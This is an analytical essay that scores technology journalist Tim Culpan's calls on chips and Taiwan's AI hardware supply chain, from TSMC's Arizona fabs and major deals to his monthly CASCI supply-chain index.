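# Tim Culpan's commentary on chips and Asian technology, from Bloomberg Opinion to Culpium

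## Who Tim Culpan is and how his work can be judged

Tim Culpan is a technology journalist in Taipei who writes about the companies that make chips and computers, most of them Taiwanese. He has lived in Taiwan for about 25 years. According to Ghost Island Media, a Taiwanese podcast producer that interviewed him in mid-2026, he was a technology reporter at Bloomberg News from 2006 to 2016 and a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion from 2016 to 2024, and has since written an independent newsletter, Culpium.

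### From columnist to newsletter writer

Culpan's Bloomberg column covered many subjects. Between late 2021 and February 2022, the newspaper *Asharq Al-Awsat* reprinted ten pieces, three of them about the chip industry. In others he wrote about a hacked Twitter account, rapid Covid tests and a tennis player missing from the Australian Open. By May 2023 he was also writing about AI hardware, and argued that makers of memory chips would profit from the AI boom alongside Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors.

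Culpan started the newsletter under his own name in 2024, while still at Bloomberg. *Welcome to Tim Culpan's Substack* promised perhaps one email a month, free "for a while (maybe eternity)", since his job limited outside work. He soon wrote more often. Reletter, a newsletter database, shows four posts in little more than a month, including one on plans by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC) to make chips in the US for Bitmain, one built on two charts of China's tech economy, and one arguing that the chip designer AMD had hurt its shareholders by spinning off its factories. He renamed the newsletter Culpium in January 2025. SOPA's *Awards Finalists* (2025), from the Society of Publishers in Asia, lists an honourable mention for Culpium in regional and local opinion writing. In April 2026 he added a podcast, *Supply Chained*, with Jon of Asianometry, a YouTube channel on the history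 of technology, and in mid-2026 he announced a paywall for the newsletter.

Culpan's 2022 Bloomberg columns run to several hundred words, and each makes a single argument. His newsletter, Culpium, mixes similar arguments with reports he labels "Exclusive", which rely on his own, usually unnamed, sources. *Apple Mobile Processors Are Now Made in America. By TSMC* is typical. It is short and written in the first person, and in it he admits what he doesn't know and that an earlier guess was wrong. He declines to pad it with background, and asks other outlets to credit and link to it. Bloomberg, a large news organisation, stood behind his sourcing when he wrote there. Newsletter readers have mainly his name and record to go on, so the record is worth checking.

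At Computex, Taipei's annual computer trade show, Culpan asks engineers at booth after booth the same few questions: what they worked on in the past year, what gave them the most trouble, and what people will be discussing in a year. Similar companies cluster together in the hall, so if five in a row mention heat, he told Ghost Island Media, he knows heat is the industry's problem that year. He also reads share prospectuses in full and does not use AI to write or summarise.

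### How an AI server comes to be

Most of what Culpan now covers sits somewhere along a single production chain, which he walked through in the same interview.

Nvidia and AMD design the processors that train and run AI models, but neither owns a chip factory, or fab, so they are known as fabless companies. They pay a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is usually TSMC, which makes many chips at once on a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon. About every two years, TSMC introduces a new generation of its manufacturing process, known as a node.

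Before anyone can use a finished wafer, TSMC or a specialist such as ASE has to test it, cut it into separate chips and package them. In advanced packaging, which AI processors need, the packager joins several chips and their memory into one unit. Culpan dwells on this step because people tend to forget it when they talk about TSMC's fabs in Arizona. He said that in mid-2026 wafers made there were still flown to Taiwan for packaging.

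Next, companies such as Gigabyte mount the packaged chip on a printed circuit board to form a module. Delta Electronics, which by Culpan's account had become Taiwan's third-largest company by market value, makes the power supplies. Asia Vital Components makes cooling parts, Chenbro makes metal cases, and King Slide makes the rails on which a server slides out of its rack. Some of these suppliers started out making fittings for household furniture. Finally, an assembler such as Foxconn (listed in Taipei as Hon Hai), Quanta, Wiwynn or Pegatron puts everything together. Culpan says the finished rack is nine or ten feet tall, weighs about a ton and costs seven or eight million dollars.

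Companies must build and equip the fabs before any of this can begin. ASML of the Netherlands and various American and Japanese firms supply much of the machinery. Taiwan also has its own builders and toolmakers, including Chroma ATE, which makes test equipment.

Ghost Island Media puts Taiwan's share of the world's AI hardware at 90%, but Culpan said in the interview that Taiwanese companies carry out some of these steps in Vietnam, Mexico or Houston, and that Foxconn reports making more AI servers in the United States than anywhere else. His claim that Taiwan controls the chain is therefore stronger as a claim about which companies run it than about where the machines are built.

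### How to score a call

A "call" is a dated claim by Culpan that later evidence can support or contradict. The evidence that counts depends on the type of claim.

When Culpan reports from sources, he claims that something is already true and that insiders know it. Such a report can be confirmed by a company statement, a filing, a product that engineers can take apart, or another outlet with its own sources. Outlets that only repeat the report add no evidence, and a "no comment" from the company neither confirms nor refutes it. Reports about plans are harder to check because a company can drop a plan that was real when he wrote about it, so whether or not the plan goes ahead proves little about the report's accuracy.

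An estimate from data is easier to check, because anyone with the same accounts can redo the arithmetic, and later disclosures can show whether he was close. Even with correct arithmetic, the estimate can be wrong if the data measure something other than what he is estimating.

Forecasts need a date and a threshold to be judged, and columnists seldom give either. Without them, readers have to choose the time frame themselves, and their choice can determine whether the forecast looks right. Culpan deserves more credit for a surprising forecast than for one that is usually safe, such as predicting that a newcomer to chipmaking will fail. He also deserves more credit if events went his way for the reason he gave. If he doubts a deal because of its price and a regulator then blocks it, he hasn't been proved right about the price.

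Readers can check a policy argument's factual premises and its claims about cause and effect. No event can settle the whole argument, because part of it is a view about what governments ought to want.

Bloomberg keeps its columns behind a paywall, so many people read them in syndicated copies, which vary in headline and length. Malaysia's *The Star* shows non-subscribers two paragraphs of one column as *Chips Act skips US leaders for Asian winners* (2022), while India's *Business Standard* ran nearly all of it as *Will $52 bn move the US to within striking distance* (2022). A headline is therefore poor evidence of what Culpan claimed. A few predictions also cannot show how often someone who wrote a column for eight years was right. Any selection, including the three columns from 2022 that follow, will lean towards deals that later collapsed, because these are easy to find and score.

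### Vedanta and Foxconn

On 14 February 2022, Foxconn and Vedanta, an Indian mining group, announced a joint venture to make chips in India. In their press release, carried in CXOToday's *Vedanta and Foxconn sign MOU for manufacturing semiconductors in India* (2022), the partners linked the plan to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's hopes for a domestic chip industry. Culpan responded the same week in *India's Latest Chip Venture Is Little More Than a Piece of Paper*.

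Culpan pointed out that a memorandum of understanding is not binding. Foxconn was offering $118.7 million for 40% of the venture, which he reckoned would barely pay for a design team, and even a billion dollars from Vedanta would not be enough to start chipmaking from scratch. Vedanta also had little experience of technology manufacturing. It was unclear what the venture would sell. Even GlobalFoundries, a large and experienced foundry, had struggled to string together profitable quarters making chips to order, and selling its own chips would require the venture to have a design division as well. Culpan concluded that the companies were really teaming up to ask for a share of the almost $7 billion that India was offering to electronics manufacturers.

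The partners got a little further in September 2022, when they reached an agreement with the state of Gujarat on a plant, part of a plan worth 1.54 trillion rupees, according to Times of India's *Make in India semiconductors* (2022). The agreement was another memorandum. In July 2023 Foxconn said that it would "not move forward" and left the venture to Vedanta. Fortune (2023) put the plan at $19.4 billion, which makes Foxconn's announced contribution about 0.6% of the total.

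This was a good call, though a fairly easy one. His description was accurate when he wrote it, and his main point, that the commitment was thin, fits what followed. But he gave no date and never quite said that the venture would fail. Others had doubts too. Outlook Business' *Why Foxconn's Exit May Not Be Bad News For Vedanta's Semiconductor Venture* notes that Vedanta's debts and inexperience had caused concern from the start. SemiAnalysis' *India's Semiconductor Scam* explains that India's subsidy rules required applicants to own or license technology ready for production. Culpan didn't mention this obstacle, and he counted Foxconn's technical skill among the venture's strengths. One partner's exit from one project is also little evidence for or against his broader advice to temper hopes for Indian chipmaking.

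### Intel and Tower

The day after the Vedanta announcement, Intel, the American processor maker, agreed to buy Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, for $53 a share, or about $5.4 billion (Intel, 2022). In *Intel's Gelsinger Is Spending Shareholder Money for Lofty Goals*, Culpan liked the strategy but not the price. Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, wanted to make chips for outside customers, and Culpan thought buying capacity was one of the smartest moves open to him. But Intel was paying more than 35 times Tower's earnings for the previous year, and 60% above its market value at the start of the week. Culpan wrote that a buyer can justify such a price if the target is likely to grow into the valuation, but "Tower is not such a company." Tower's revenue was projected to have grown 19% in 2021, against 26.2% for the chip industry.

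The arithmetic holds up. In *Intel's latest $5.4B takeover is a big bet*, Morris (2022) independently calculated a 61% premium and a price of about 36 times operating profit.

The deal collapsed in August 2023. Intel (2023) blamed its inability to get regulatory approvals in time and paid Tower a $353 million termination fee. Tower had "no indications" about one required approval by the deadline, according to *Tower Announces Termination of Intel Acquisition Agreement* (Tower Semiconductor, 2023). The missing approval was China's, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). Culpan had made no prediction about regulators, so the collapse doesn't count for or against him.

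Tower's later share price is a better test of the price Intel offered, but the result depends heavily on the date chosen. In October 2023 Culpan looked right, because the shares had dropped to less than half of Intel's offer (Globes, *Tower is priced as a growth company*). By April 2026 he looked badly wrong. Tower was worth $22 billion, over four times what Intel had agreed to pay, largely because of demand from data centres for its silicon photonics, chips that move data as light. Tower's sales of these chips rose from $28 million in 2023 to $238 million in 2025. The shares then lost 63.5% in six months, but after a one-day jump (Globes, *Huang's Nvidia comeback sends Tower soaring*, 2026) they stood at $136.81 on 23 November 2026, still more than two and a half times Intel's offer of $53 a share.

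Profit is a fairer measure than share price, because share prices move with enthusiasm and Culpan's claim was about growth. CTech's *Tower's surge continues as valuation crosses $20 billion mark* reports that Tower expects to triple its 2025 net profit to $750 million by 2028, which implies a 2025 profit of about $250 million. Intel's price of $5.4 billion would have been roughly 22 times that. By this measure, Tower grew into the price within about four years, and Culpan's call was wrong.

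In Culpan's defence, he was judging by total revenue, in which the photonics business hardly showed at the time. It is also far from certain that Intel's shareholders would have enjoyed the gain. Tower's chief executive, Russell Ellwanger, credits part of its success to a merger agreement that left Tower free to decide its own spending while the deal was pending, and Tower put much of its effort into photonics. Intel's foundry strategy, meanwhile, "did not take off", according to Globes' *Tower flourishes after Intel deal cancellation*.

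### Who gained from the CHIPS Act

In late July 2022, days before the CHIPS Act became law, Culpan predicted which companies would get its money. The Act provided $52.7 billion over five years, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2024), to rebuild American chip production. Culpan expected Intel to be a big winner and Texas Instruments to benefit. He thought TSMC, Samsung and GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese maker of blank wafers, would probably receive funds too. He expected Nvidia, Qualcomm and Broadcom to miss out because they design chips but don't manufacture them.

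He did well on the names. Wolf Street's *Intel to Get $23 Billion in Government Grants, Loans* (2024) describes the package the government offered Intel in March 2024, which included up to $11 billion in loans. Intel expected to claim another $25 billion in tax credits. The Commerce Department later made awards to the other four companies. The names were easier to pick than this suggests, because the Act paid for factories, several of these companies had already asked for money, and a company without factories had little basis for applying.

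He got a basic fact wrong when he wrote that three-quarters of the money was for testing, assembly and packaging. The fraction is about right, since the main fund held $39 billion, but the fund's purpose was much broader. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023) explains that most of it would go towards building, expanding and equipping fabs and other companies in the supply chain. The error also seems inconsistent with his own argument, because a few lines later he predicted that chips from Arizona would fly straight to Asia for testing and packaging.

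That prediction has held so far, by his own account in 2026. The number he attached to it has held up less well. In 2022 he put TSMC's Arizona factory at 1% of the company's global capacity. By 2026, with TSMC planning many more fabs there, he told Ghost Island Media that the US share would end up in the low to mid single digits. Both figures are his own estimates and support his view that the Act would barely reduce American reliance on foreign factories.

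His larger complaint was that Congress had rewarded "America's semiconductor laggards" and foreign companies while ignoring the designers who lead the field. The awards fit that description, but this doesn't prove Congress made a mistake. It was trying to close a gap in manufacturing, so the money was always going to go to manufacturers. Culpan partly conceded this when he wrote that Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm would benefit anyway once their suppliers had fabs in the United States.

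## Reports from inside TSMC's supply chain

Between September 2024 and February 2026, Culpan published four exclusives about whose chips TSMC was making on its advanced nodes, and where. All four rely on unnamed sources, and TSMC does not discuss its customers.

### Apple's chips in Arizona

In September 2024 Culpium reported that TSMC's first Arizona fab was already making the A16, the processor in Apple's iPhone 14 Pro, in "small, but significant, numbers". (The chip is unrelated to TSMC's A16 node.) Culpan's sources told him that the fab was using N4P, the same process TSMC used for the chip in Taiwan. The fab's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, was only slightly lower than in Taiwan. The project was on track for its production target of the first half of 2025. A TSMC spokeswoman said that work was going to plan and declined to comment on clients.

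Later evidence supports most of this, including the process and the customer. TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Profit Soars 663% YoY in 1H26* (2026), citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, dates the start of 4nm mass production in Arizona to the last quarter of 2024, which fits a report of small volumes that September. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2025 Overseas Split* (2026), citing another Taiwanese outlet, Mirror Media, lists Apple among the fab's customers, along with Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Neither article names the chip, and the yield figure still comes only from Culpan's sources.

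In the second exclusive, Culpium's *Apple Doubles Down with Second Chip at TSMC Arizona* (January 2025), Culpan reported that the fab had begun making a chip package for the Apple Watch. He was "99% sure" it was the S9, partly because the S9 derives from the A16 and TSMC made it in Taiwan on the same family of processes. He added that AMD's Ryzen 9000 processor was also in production, and that the fab was making about 10,000 wafers a month and would reach 24,000 when TSMC finished the fab's second half. He later corrected the Ryzen's codename in a note at the top of the post. This is the least verified of the four reports. Mirror Media's customer list includes Apple but doesn't confirm the watch chip, and it doesn't include AMD.

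In the same post Culpan called it "highly probable" that pressure from Washington would make TSMC spin off its Arizona business "way into the future". There has been no sign of this so far. TSMC still owned all of the subsidiary in early 2026. In October, Wei, its chairman and chief executive, insisted that TSMC would have to run a possible fab in Texas, according to now Finance's *台積電第三季多賺68% 正評估德州建廠可能*.

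### Profits in Arizona

Culpan did worse at predicting the fab's earnings than at reporting what it was making. In December 2024, Culpium's *A $65 Billion Unprofitable Monopoly* forecast that TSMC's leading-edge American capacity would lose money into the 2030s.

Culpan started from TSMC's own guidance that overseas fabs would cut its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by two to three percentage points. TSMC was heading for about $90 billion of revenue in 2024, so with 5% growth the cut would cost it around $2.5 billion of gross profit the following year. Sunny Lin, an analyst at the bank UBS, had calculated that the overseas fabs' own gross margin could be close to zero. If so, Culpan argued, Arizona would almost certainly show a loss after operating costs. Each fab would become profitable as it aged, but by then a newer one would be reducing overall profit,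 with fabs due to scale up in 2025, 2028 and 2030. He also suggested that TSMC might be setting its American prices just low enough to lose a little money, because a loss-making business looks less like a monopoly.

The subsidiary made a profit in its first full year of mass production. TrendForce reported a net profit of NT$16.1 billion, or roughly $500 million, in 2025, after a loss of NT$14.3 billion in 2024. TSMC's annual report gives an operating profit of NT$5.4 billion on revenue of NT$66.8 billion. Culpan had expected an operating loss, so the operating figure is the fairer test, and it shows he was wrong.

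Results since then have been uneven. According to TrendForce (2025), quarterly profit fell from NT$4.2 billion to NT$41 million in the third quarter of 2025, when a shortage of industrial gas disrupted production. Profit recovered to a record NT$36.1 billion in the first half of 2026. Analysts expect depreciation to reduce profits as more fabs open, starting with a 3nm fab in the second half of 2027. Arizona could therefore still become unprofitable before 2030, as Culpan's account of overlapping fabs implies. But his prediction that the first fab would lose money for a few years proved wrong almost immediately.

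In a footnote, Culpan allowed that the first fab might be profitable by about 2030, when it would no longer be leading-edge. His forecast was plainly about that fab. It could be defended on the grounds that none of TSMC's American capacity is leading-edge now, since Arizona does not yet make N2, the company's newest node in production, but then the forecast would not apply to any of TSMC's existing American fabs.

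The accounts offer a better defence. Two percentage points of TSMC's 2025 revenue is about NT$76 billion, more than Arizona's entire revenue that year. Either the overseas fabs reduced TSMC's margin less than management had warned, or TSMC books some of their costs outside the subsidiaries. If it does book costs elsewhere, the published profit overstates Arizona's performance, and Lin's estimate may have been closer to the truth than it looks. Even so, nothing now supports the idea that TSMC was aiming for a visible loss.

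### The American share of capacity

In an interview with Ghost Island Media, Culpan forecast that the American share of capacity would be in the low to mid single digits, counting every fab that TSMC had announced and every one then rumoured. He expected Taiwan to keep about 90%.

The single-digit figure is about right for the present. Culpan said the completed first fab in Arizona would make 24,000 wafers a month, or 288,000 a year. That would be about 2% of the capacity of TSMC's four largest sites, all in Taiwan, which can make more than 13 million 12-inch wafers a year. The Arizona fab's share of profit was similar, at about 2.4% for the first half of 2026, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Overseas Plants in US and Japan Report H1 Profits*.

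TrendForce cites an expectation that the Arizona site will eventually hold ten fabs. If each were the size of the first, they would make about 2.9 million wafers a year. For that to be 6% of the total, TSMC would need capacity for 48 million, nearly four times what its four big sites have now. A lower estimate of Arizona's output assumes the site only just qualifies as a "gigafab", TSMC's term for a large cluster of fabs, which SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* defines as one making more than 100,000 wafers a month. At that minimum, 6% would require a worldwide total of 20 million a year. This seems possible, since TSMC has nearly 25 fabs under way around the world, according to SETN's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度*. So Culpan's figure can come true only if Arizona ends up near the bottom of the plausible range.

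Total capacity also includes many old fabs that make cheap, mature chips. Live in the Future's *$265 Billion Buys You 30%. The Other 70% Still Runs Through Taiwan* puts the planned American share of leading-edge capacity at 30%. That is a secondary source, so its figure should be treated as approximate, but it doesn't conflict with Culpan's. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* estimates N2 capacity at around 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If 30% of that were in the US, it would equal only 2.5% of the capacity of TSMC's four big sites. AI processors need the advanced nodes, so the US could have a single-digit share of all wafers but a much larger share of the ones that American AI companies want.

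Culpan's other forecast in the interview was right about both the amount and the rough timing. He said he knew from his sources that Wei would make another big American pledge "in the next few months", taking the total from $165 billion to over $200 billion. In July 2026 TSMC promised a further $100 billion for "four or more" fabs in Arizona, according to The Jordan Times' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC to invest another $100b in Arizona fabs*, which brought the total to $265 billion. Morningstar's *TSMC Ends 2025 With a Bang as AI Keeps Boosting Profits* had already relayed a Wall Street Journal report in January that several more fabs were coming, but Culpan added the size and timing of the pledge.

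### Nvidia passes Apple

In January 2026, while TSMC was expanding in Arizona, Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* reported that Apple was no longer assured of room in TSMC's fabs. Wei had visited Apple's headquarters the previous August to announce the largest price rise in years. Culpan's sources told him that Apple also had a worse problem, because it now had to compete with Nvidia and AMD for wafers. AI processors are physically large, so each one uses up more of a wafer.

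Culpan also wrote that Nvidia had "likely" been TSMC's largest customer in at least one or two quarters of 2025. He thought it might have led for the whole year and, if not, almost certainly would in 2026. He based this on his sources and on public growth rates. Nvidia's sales were set to rise 62% in its fiscal year, while he estimated that Apple's product revenue would grow 3.6%. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told him "We don't discuss that" when he asked about the ranking.

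Unusually for an exclusive, the article said readers would be able to check it against TSMC's annual report, which gives revenue from the company's largest customers. In the 2025 edition, Customer A accounts for 19% of revenue and Customer B for 17%. A year earlier, their shares were 12% and 22%.

TSMC doesn't name Customer A or Customer B, but they are easy to identify as Nvidia and Apple. Revenue from Customer A rose 106%, to NT$727 billion. Revenue from Customer B rose 3.3%, close to Culpan's estimate of Apple's growth. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia reportedly overtook Apple to become TSMC's biggest customer in 2025* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also said his company overtook Apple. The annual report doesn't split revenue by quarter, but a company that leads over a full year must have led in at least one quarter.

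This is the best of the four exclusives for judging Culpan's accuracy, and the call was harder than it might appear. If he had applied the growth rates he quoted to the two companies' 2024 payments to TSMC, he would have put Apple ahead, with about NT$647 billion to Nvidia's roughly NT$571 billion. That ranking would have been wrong, because Nvidia's spending at TSMC grew much faster than its own sales. His sources seem to have known something that the public figures didn't show, and if anything he was too cautious.

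The claim that Apple was struggling for capacity is harder to check. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* supports the general picture, estimating that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, with almost nothing left for phones and ordinary processors. But this is a model of the market, and it doesn't establish that TSMC turned down any order from Apple. Culpan reported a month later that Apple was the first customer for N2, so it still had some priority at TSMC. He expects the balance to shift towards Apple again around 2028, when TSMC plans to introduce A14, which it is designing for phones as well as servers.

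### N2 sells out

In *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* (Culpium, February 2026), Culpan cited sources who said that TSMC was urging customers to apply for N2 capacity as far ahead as the second quarter of 2027, and that large allotments for the next two years were nearly gone.

He also explained how booking works. Customers tell TSMC how many wafers they will need each quarter, TSMC decides how many each will get, and they pay to lock in their share. By early 2026 that payment was due about six months before production began. Making and packaging the chips took another four to six months, so a designer had to commit up to a year before delivery. A customer could pay a large premium for a last-minute batch, called a "hot lot", but TSMC did not guarantee it.

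Wccftech's *TSMC's 2nm Capacity Completely Sold Out At Two Local Plants For 2026* (2025) had already reported the previous October that no N2 capacity was left for 2026, so Culpan's news was that the shortage extended through 2027 and beyond. PC Gamer's *TSMC is reportedly sold out until 2028* later relayed a similar account from the South Korean newspaper Chosun, which cited several sources. That is good support, though both accounts rely on unnamed sources. The wait is also a little less dramatic than the headline suggests, because TSMC told investors that it normally works with customers at least two to three years in advance, according to a transcript on SemiWiki.

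### Is TSMC building too slowly?

In his January article, Culpan rejected as "wrong, and unfair" an accusation by Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, that TSMC was "unwilling/unable to expand capacity fast enough to meet Nvidia's book", meaning Nvidia's orders. Evans had quoted a 2024 remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that under-investing was a much greater risk than over-investing.

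His defence is that Pichai's rule suits Google but not TSMC. In 2024, capital expenditure came to more than 33% of TSMC's revenue, against 15% at Google's parent, Alphabet, and 2.5% at Nvidia. A company charges this spending against profit over several years, as depreciation, even if nobody wants the output. Depreciation made up 45% of TSMC's cost of revenue, 10% of Alphabet's and 5.7% of Nvidia's. He argues that if the boom ended, TSMC would be left with the cost of capacity its customers no longer needed.

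To see how much this matters, suppose sales fall by 30%, depreciation stays the same and all other production costs also fall by 30%. Culpan's round figures for 2024, $50 billion of gross profit on $90 billion of revenue, give TSMC a starting gross margin of 55.6%. He puts Nvidia's at over 70%, so this example uses 70%.

| Per $100 of original sales | TSMC before | TSMC after | Nvidia before | Nvidia after |
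|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales | 100.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| Depreciation | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Other production costs | 24.4 | 17.1 | 28.3 | 19.8 |
| Gross profit | 55.6 | 32.9 | 70.0 | 48.5 |
| Gross margin | 55.6% | 47.0% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

The same slump would cut TSMC's margin by more than eight points and Nvidia's by less than one, so Culpan is right that it would hurt the foundry far more. But TSMC would still have a gross margin of 47%, far from the "big disaster" that Wei warned of when he explained his caution to investors.

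The example probably understates how far TSMC's margin would fall, because a slump would likely arrive just as fabs ordered during the boom were opening, which would raise depreciation. If depreciation rose by half while sales fell 30%, the margin would be about 33%. Nvidia risks being left with unsold stock, but Culpan calculated that it could have written off its whole inventory in October 2025 and still had a gross margin close to TSMC's.

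Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, accepts nearly all of this. In *TSMC Risk*, published the same month, Thompson calls TSMC "extremely rational" but argues that its caution passes the risk to the big cloud companies, which lose revenue when they can't get enough chips. TSMC's capital expenditure fell in both 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT had set off a rush of spending by those companies. Fabs take two to three years to build, so the lower spending helped cause the shortage of 2026. Thompson thinks customers should help Samsung or Intel become real competitors, because only the fear of losing business will persuade TSMC to take more risk.

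Culpan's ratios explain why TSMC would suffer from building too much, but they can't show whether it built enough. Events in 2026 suggest it built too little. Wei said in January that customers were telling him "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". TSMC then expected revenue to grow by close to 30% in 2026, but it raised that forecast to slightly more than 40% by July and about 44% by October. It also raised its planned capital expenditure for the year from between $52 billion and $56 billion to as much as $64 billion, a figure it kept in October, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC has record profit of NT$ 763 billion in the 3rd quarter* (2026).

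Even the higher sum is only about 36% of the revenue TSMC now expects, not much above the share in 2024. TSMC has been spending roughly in proportion to its current sales. That is prudent, but because fabs take years to build and demand is growing so fast, it almost guarantees that capacity will lag behind demand.

TSMC's gross margin has also risen since Culpan wrote. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports that it was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, even though the start of 2nm production lowered it. With a margin that high, TSMC could survive a good deal of overbuilding.

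TSMC still has reason to be cautious. Radar Digital reports that the company remains wary about 2027, and a crash in AI spending would quickly make its critics look reckless. The advance payments Culpan described in his N2 report offer little protection because they cover months of production, while a fab has to bring in revenue for many years. Culpan has a stronger argument than Evans on the narrower question of whether TSMC can be expected to invest like Google or Nvidia. But the evidence so far favours Thompson on whether the world would have been better off with more TSMC fabs in 2026.

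## Measuring the AI build-out from Taiwanese company accounts

For the rest of the supply chain, Culpan relies less on sources and more on company accounts. Taiwan requires every listed company to publish its monthly sales by the 10th of the following month. In Culpium's *Tracking the AI Compute Rollout With Taiwan Monthly Data*, Culpan explained how to use these filings and wrote that he knew of no other country with such regular and standardised disclosure. In April 2026 he began turning the filings into the Culpium AI Supply Chain Index (CASCI), a monthly number meant to measure growth in the AI hardware business.

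### From filings to one number

Culpan outlined the method in Culpium's *Introducing the World's Most Powerful AI-Buildout Tracking Tool*. More than 1,000 companies file monthly sales. He used their annual reports, earnings statements and client announcements to identify about three dozen that earn a significant share of revenue from AI and are major players in their part of the market. He sorts them into four tiers: upstream (chips and components), mid-stream (modules, power, cooling and mechanical parts), downstream (server assembly) and capacity (building and equipping fabs).

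He then has to decide how much each company should count. Suppose an index had two companies, one with sales of $100 that grow by 10% and one with sales of $1 that fall by half. If they are weighted by sales, the index rises 9.4% and barely reflects the small company's collapse. If they are weighted equally, the index falls 20%, even though total sales rose. Culpan rejects both approaches for reasons like these. TSMC and Foxconn would dominate an index weighted by size, and equal weights would make a tiny maker of circuit boards count as much as a company that spends $50 billion a year.

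He says he instead uses weighting and smoothing techniques that the OECD and the US Federal Reserve apply to their statistics. Smoothing evens out jumps between months, so one late shipment doesn't look like a change of trend. Each month he publishes the overall number, the change, a label for the phase of the cycle and a description of each tier. He calls the index proprietary and does not publish the full list of companies, their weights or the formula, so nobody else can recalculate it.

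It is unclear what a point on the index means. DIGITIMES, a Taipei technology news and research company, adds up the same kind of filings. Chen (2026), in *Taiwan's March supply chain data makes the AI acceleration case*, put the combined March revenue of Taiwan's AI hardware companies at $69.7 billion, 63% more than a year earlier, which is equivalent to growth of about 4% a month. CASCI rose by less than 0.2% in March and by 7% over the next four months. So it can't be a simple running total of sales. It behaves more like a measure of sales growth, though heavy smoothing could explain part of the difference.

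### The readings for 2026

| Month | CASCI | Change | Server assembly, as Culpan described it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| March | 135.7 | +0.2 | Strong growth, but no faster for three months |
| April | 137.8 | +2.1 | Growth rate unchanged, the mildest in many months |
| May | 139.5 | +1.7 | Significant weakness |
| June | 140.9 | +1.4 | Weakest growth in at least six months |
| July | 145.3 | +4.4 | Rebound |

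Every reading was a record, and each published change matches the difference from the previous month's reading, so Culpan doesn't seem to have revised any of them. The movement in server assembly was more interesting. In the first edition, Culpium's *CASCI Composite Signals Hot AI Server Growth* (2026), he wrote that assemblers were in "wait-and-see mode". A month later, in Culpium's *CASCI Composite Shows AI Chip Strength as Mid-Stream Output Slows* (2026), he saw early signs of a possible pause in AI server growth, because assembly had stopped accelerating and its parts suppliers were slowing down.

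In Culpium's *CASCI Data Points to Massive AI Capacity Ramp* (2026), Culpan reported significant weakness among assemblers in May but thought it "too early to be concerned". New servers were on the way, including ones based on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next platform, and he thought the weak month might be a temporary reset.

By June he was more worried, because chip sales were speeding up while assembly slowed for a second month. In Culpium's *AI Server Makers are Under Strain, CASCI Data Shows* (2026), he called this a warning sign that inventory might pile up if assemblers couldn't absorb components quickly enough. He told readers to watch whether big server buyers stopped raising their spending plans.

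Culpium's July report, *AI Server Growth Rebounds After Months of Weakness, CASCI Data Shows* (2026), showed the index's largest gain in six months. Culpan now wrote that shortages of parts other than memory were holding suppliers back.

### Was the June warning wrong?

Culpan heavily hedged his warning of an inventory glut, and the glut hasn't arrived. He wrote that inventory "may" build up "if" assemblers fell behind, but he gave no date or amount, so readers can't tell whether the warning was early or wrong. As he had acknowledged in his guide, monthly filings don't record inventory, so CASCI could at most suggest a glut.

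Other evidence points away from weak demand. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, a release from the research firm IDC, found that server revenue in the second quarter was 52% higher than a year earlier, with both shipments and prices rising. That quarter includes all three months that worried Culpan. His own test gave the same result. In late July, TrendForce reported in its *3Q26 Server Market Report* (2026) that cloud companies were keeping their capital expenditure high. Some inventory may still have built up, since a server's expensive parts sit in a warehouse when one cheap part is missing. But that would be a supply problem, and in June he was questioning whether the demand existed.

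His May explanation has held up better. According to the rule of thumb in his guide, companies package chips 6 to 12 months before the final product is available, build modules 3 to 6 months before, and do the final assembly in the last 6 months. If chipmakers are preparing for a new generation of servers, their sales should accelerate well before the assemblers' do. Strong chip sales and weak assembly sales could therefore indicate either a product changeover or the start of a glut. A changeover was under way. According to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power the world is adding, Nvidia had recently started shipping Rubin chips but had booked no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter.

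Culpan also misjudged the mid-stream tier. In May he wrote that its slow growth had lasted so long that it was "not a temporary blip". In June the tier had its largest acceleration in six months. Two of his readings reversed within a month, which suggests that monthly figures for single tiers are too noisy to support his conclusions.

Culpan deserves some credit for noticing the spring slowdown, but others saw it too. DIGITIMES's *News tagged Taiwan monthly tracker* lists an article from 12 April, the day before the first edition of CASCI, on how long the server boom could last "as growth begins to slow".

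### What sales figures can hide

Culpan promotes CASCI mainly for using actual revenue instead of surveys. Revenue can still mislead, especially for assemblers, because they usually buy a server's parts and count them in their own sales when they sell the server.

If a server sells for $100, including $10 of memory, and the price of memory doubles, an assembler that passes on the increase will report 10% higher sales without selling any more servers. Culpan treats reselling memory as an advantage for his measure. Taiwan has no large memory makers, but Foxconn's sales include the memory it buys from SK Hynix of South Korea, so CASCI indirectly reflects the memory market. He doesn't say whether or how he separates higher prices from higher output.

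Consignment has the opposite effect. If the client starts buying $50 worth of the parts itself and ships them to the factory, the assembler's sales drop from $100 to $50 for the same server. Culpan wrote in June that many assemblers had moved more of their components to consignment. He said his analysis showed that the shift explained only part of the slowdown, but he didn't publish the analysis. With memory prices pushing sales up and consignment pushing them down, an outsider can't tell how much of the June weakness was real.

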